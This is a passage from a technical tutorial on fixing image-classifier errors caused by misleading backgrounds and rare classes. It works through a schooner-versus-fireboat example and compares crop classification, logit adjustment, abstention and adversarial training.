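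The extra computation is negligible. One graphics processor produced 100,000 of the combined embeddings, enough for 1,000 pictures, in under three seconds. The weak point is how the program recognises background. If CLIP matches patches of spray to "fireboat", a listed class, the program may treat them as part of the object and leave their influence in place. A tester should check which patches the program counted as background before trusting the corrected label.

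### Recognising the object and the whole picture separately

Suppressing the background throws away useful evidence when the object is small or partly hidden. Janouskova and colleagues instead classify the object and the whole picture separately, then choose between the two answers. A detector proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score $w$, which measures how much the box looks like a complete object. The classifier labels each crop with some confidence $p$, and the program keeps the crop with the highest product $wp$. It uses that crop's label if

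$$w_{\text{crop}}\;p_{\text{crop}} > w_{\max}\;p_{\text{whole}}$$

and the label of the whole picture otherwise, where $w_{\max}$ is the highest objectness score of any box.

The table gives accuracy for the supervised classifier ConvNeXt and the vision-language model SigLIP 2, neither of them retrained.

| Photographs | ConvNeXt, whole picture | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP 2, whole picture | SigLIP 2, combined |
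|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 82.4% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 73.1% |

Combining the answers helped most on unusual photographs and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. A simple centre crop did almost as well on ObjectNet but reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A, so finding the object mattered much more on ImageNet-A.

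The rule would fail on the harbour photograph. Suppose the schooner has the highest objectness score, 0.6. Without the spray, the model labels it "schooner" with 75% confidence, which gives a product of 0.45. The model labels the whole picture "fireboat" with 87% confidence, which gives a product of 0.52, so the rule would choose the wrong label. A tight box around the vessel would probably also include spray between the masts, which would further reduce the model's confidence in "schooner".

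Janouskova and colleagues saw a similar problem on a dog-breed dataset whose backgrounds change between training and test. After retraining, a classifier that used only the crops was right 94.3% of the time, but adding the whole picture back lowered this to 83.0%. They also found no gain with very large supervised models, because of failures to locate the object. The method needs a detector and several runs of the classifier per picture, and its test should report separate results for the crop, the whole picture and the two combined.

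### Undoing the frequency penalty

None of these methods directly removes the bias against a rare class. Logit adjustment does, and Menon and colleagues describe two versions of it. The simpler one corrects the logits of a finished model, as *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) sets out:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\,\bigl[f_y(x) - \tau\ln\pi_y\bigr]$$

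Here $\pi_y$ is the share of training pictures that belong to class $y$, and $\tau$ is normally 1. The other version adds $\tau\ln\pi_y$ to each logit during training only. The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the network does not have to build them into its own logits.

In the invented port, 1,000 training photographs showed fireboats and 100 showed schooners. For a schooner on grey water, the logits might be 3.8 for "schooner" and 5.0 for "fireboat", which gives odds of 0.3 to 1 for "schooner". The schooner's share of the training pictures is 1/11, so its logit rises by 2.4 to 6.2. The fireboat's share is 10/11, so its logit rises by 0.1 to 5.1. The schooner's logit is again higher by 1.1, which restores odds of 3 to 1 for "schooner" and a two-class confidence of 75%.

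The correction can be much larger. In the snake collection, the most common species had 6,472 pictures and the rarest had 5, a difference of 7.2 in logits, or odds of almost 1,300 to 1.

With spray in the picture, the port's model starts from log-odds of −4.2 for "schooner". Adjustment raises this to −1.9, so the label stays "fireboat" with 87% confidence. Raising $\tau$ could change the label, but it would correct for class frequency when the error comes from context. At $\tau=2$, the model barely labels the schooner in spray correctly. At $\tau=3$, it would also label a fireboat on plain grey water "schooner" if the log-odds for that image were −3.0 before the frequency penalty.

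Helping rare classes usually means losing some accuracy on common ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares logit adjustment with class-balanced sampling, which shows the network every class equally often. The test used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many training pictures as the smallest. All three rows also include an augmentation that varies the backgrounds.

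| Method | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using both methods overcorrects. Rare classes gained another 5.3 points, but common ones lost 13.7. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious it is to mislabel a schooner compared with a fireboat.

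Corrections based on the number of training pictures in each class can also be wrong, because a trained model's probabilities can imply different class frequencies from those counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the penalty from these probabilities instead. This added 0.2 to 1.7 points on two image collections with uneven class sizes, for models that already used other methods for handling rare classes.

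If every picture matters equally, rather than every class, the adjustment should replace the training frequencies with the class frequencies where the model is used. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes a variant called LADE that does this. If two fireboats enter the port for every schooner, the log-odds on grey water should be 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of a schooner.

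The adjustment takes almost no computation, but it would raise the score of the red-sailed schooner from the earlier example without teaching the network anything about it. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the formula assumes a class looks the same in training and in use, and this is often untrue when the class has few training pictures. The adjustment can be tested by measuring accuracy separately for each class, and separately for schooners in familiar and unfamiliar views.

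### Collecting and retrieving photographs

More photographs can correct the frequency, the context and the view if someone chooses the right ones. In the port's collection, 800 of the 1,000 fireboat pictures contain spray, compared with 4 of the 100 schooner pictures, so fireboats outnumber schooners 200 to 1 among pictures with spray. The vessel's appearance favours "schooner" by 3 to 1, so the collection needs about 267 pictures of schooners in spray to make the odds even, which is 263 more than it has. Only 4% of ordinary schooner photographs contain spray, so getting those 263 by collecting at random would take about 6,600 photographs.

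The new pictures should show many different vessels and fountains, because Alcorn and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained on 263 photographs of one schooner could learn that particular hull rather than schooners in general. To check for this, the test set should contain vessels and fountains that don't appear in the training pictures.

Finding existing images costs less than taking new photographs. Engineers search a large set of captioned web images for "schooner", remove the beer glasses and covered wagons that share the name, and use an image embedding to find pictures similar to the one the model misclassified. People then check the labels. Engineers can retrain the whole network on these images, or only its last layer. They can also skip retraining and compare each new photograph with the stored images, giving it the label of its nearest matches.

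Untargeted collection is inefficient. Udandarao and colleagues found that each equal gain in accuracy required ten times as many examples. Retrieval also fails when the web has few relevant images, as may be the case for schooners without masts.

### Declining to answer, or answering less precisely

Even if the cause of these errors remains, a system can avoid acting on unreliable labels through abstention. The model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy on the answered pictures but lowers coverage, the share of pictures that get an answer.

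The best threshold depends on costs. If a wrong label costs $C$ and a referral costs $R$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth giving when $(1-p)C < R$, or

$$p > 1-\frac{R}{C}$$

If a wrong label wastes 20 minutes and a referral takes 2, referring a picture for review saves time on average when the model's confidence in its label is below 90%. This threshold works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, and temperature scaling does not correct overconfidence that occurs only in pictures with spray.

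The correct answer for the schooner on grey water had a confidence of 75%, and the wrong answer for the one in front of the fountain had 87%, so any threshold high enough to reject the wrong answer would also reject the correct one. Disagreement between the answers for the crop and the whole picture is a better signal here. If the crop gives "schooner" and the whole picture gives "fireboat", the system can send the photograph to a person, even though Janouskova and colleagues' rule would have picked the wrong answer.

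Using broader labels lets a system answer for some images on which it would otherwise abstain. Suppose a model assigns a photograph probabilities of 45% for "schooner", 40% for "yawl", 10% for "catamaran" and 5% for "fireboat". No single name passes a 90% threshold, but the three sailing vessels total 95%, so the system can answer "sailing vessel". A broader label can also be correct when the model's list lacks the right name. If the list has no "ketch", a photograph of one might get 55% for "yawl" and 42% for "schooner", and "sailing vessel" would still be correct.

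The following invented results for 1,000 photographs show the trade-off.

| Rule | Exact names | Coarser names | Referred | Coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the vessel | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Refer anything below 90% | 700 | 0 | 300 | 70% | 98.0% |
| Try a coarser name first | 700 | 200 | 100 | 90% | 97.8% |

Using coarser names recovers 20 points of coverage with almost no loss of accuracy, but the 200 recovered answers are less informative. The port can keep a schooner out of a fireboat channel if the model labels it "sailing vessel", but not if the label is only "vessel". In the harbour photograph, the two leading names are for a sailing vessel and a motor vessel, so the only coarser name that covers both is "vessel", which is correct but too general to help the port.

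Before adopting such a rule, the port should measure coverage and accuracy for each class on its own labelled photographs. A system with 90% coverage overall could still refer nearly every schooner, because schooners are too few to affect the average much.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the usual protection against small changes to the pixels. For each batch of training pictures, a program searches for the small change that most increases the network's penalty, then updates the weights on the altered pictures. The aim is

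$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change, $\varepsilon$ for its largest permitted size and $L$ for the penalty. If the search takes ten steps, each update needs roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Taori et al. and Hendrycks et al. found small benefits for unaltered photographs. They tested models from 2020 or earlier, so their results don't rule out a larger benefit from newer training methods.

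Adversarial training could make the harbour error worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fine texture of the rigging contributes 0.8 of the 1.1 in favour of "schooner", and the outline of the sails contributes 0.3. A small change to the image can reverse the texture's effect, so training reduces its contribution to zero, while the spray, a robust feature, keeps its weight of −3.0. The total falls from −1.9 to −2.7, and confidence in "fireboat" rises from 87% to 94%. On grey water the network still labels the ship "schooner", but a background cue of 0.3 can now change the label, compared with 1.1 before.

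To check whether adversarial training has made a network more resistant to pixel attacks but more sensitive to changes in background, a tester can compare it with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The tester measures how well each resists pixel attacks and how much accuracy each loses when the same vessels appear on grey water or in front of spray instead of their original backgrounds.

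The training also offers little protection against a chosen background, a large sticker or a written sign, because these change the picture more than the training permits. More varied training pictures should help against both chosen backgrounds and accidental errors, but an attacker can still search for a combination that the new pictures left out.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Evidence | Remaining risk |
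|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading neighbours | Paste objects beside unlikely partners | Gap down by up to 1.6 points on natural photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes, mostly from ordinary pasting | Most of the natural gap remains |
| Too few pictures in unusual settings | Generate them | Worst group on NICO up from 35.0% to 49.2% | The generator adds associations of its own |
| Misleading background, CLIP in use | Subtract the background's score | Worst group on Waterbirds up by 32.3 points on average | The program may count spray as part of the object |
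| Misleading background, detector available | Classify the object and the whole picture separately | ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A up from 10.4% to 25.6% | A confident wrong answer from the whole picture can win |
| Rare class | Logit adjustment | Rare classes at 26.1%, against 18.2% with balanced sampling | Common classes lose accuracy, and unfamiliar views stay unfamiliar |
| Rare view | Collect or retrieve matching photographs | Accuracy rises with the number of examples, though mostly in correlational studies | Suitable photographs may not exist |
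| Missing name or close rivals | Abstain or give a coarser name | Follows from the scores if they are well calibrated | Confident errors caused by context still pass |
| Small changes to the pixels | Adversarial training | Some benefit on similar video frames, hardly any on ImageNet-A | Lower ordinary accuracy and possibly more reliance on backgrounds |
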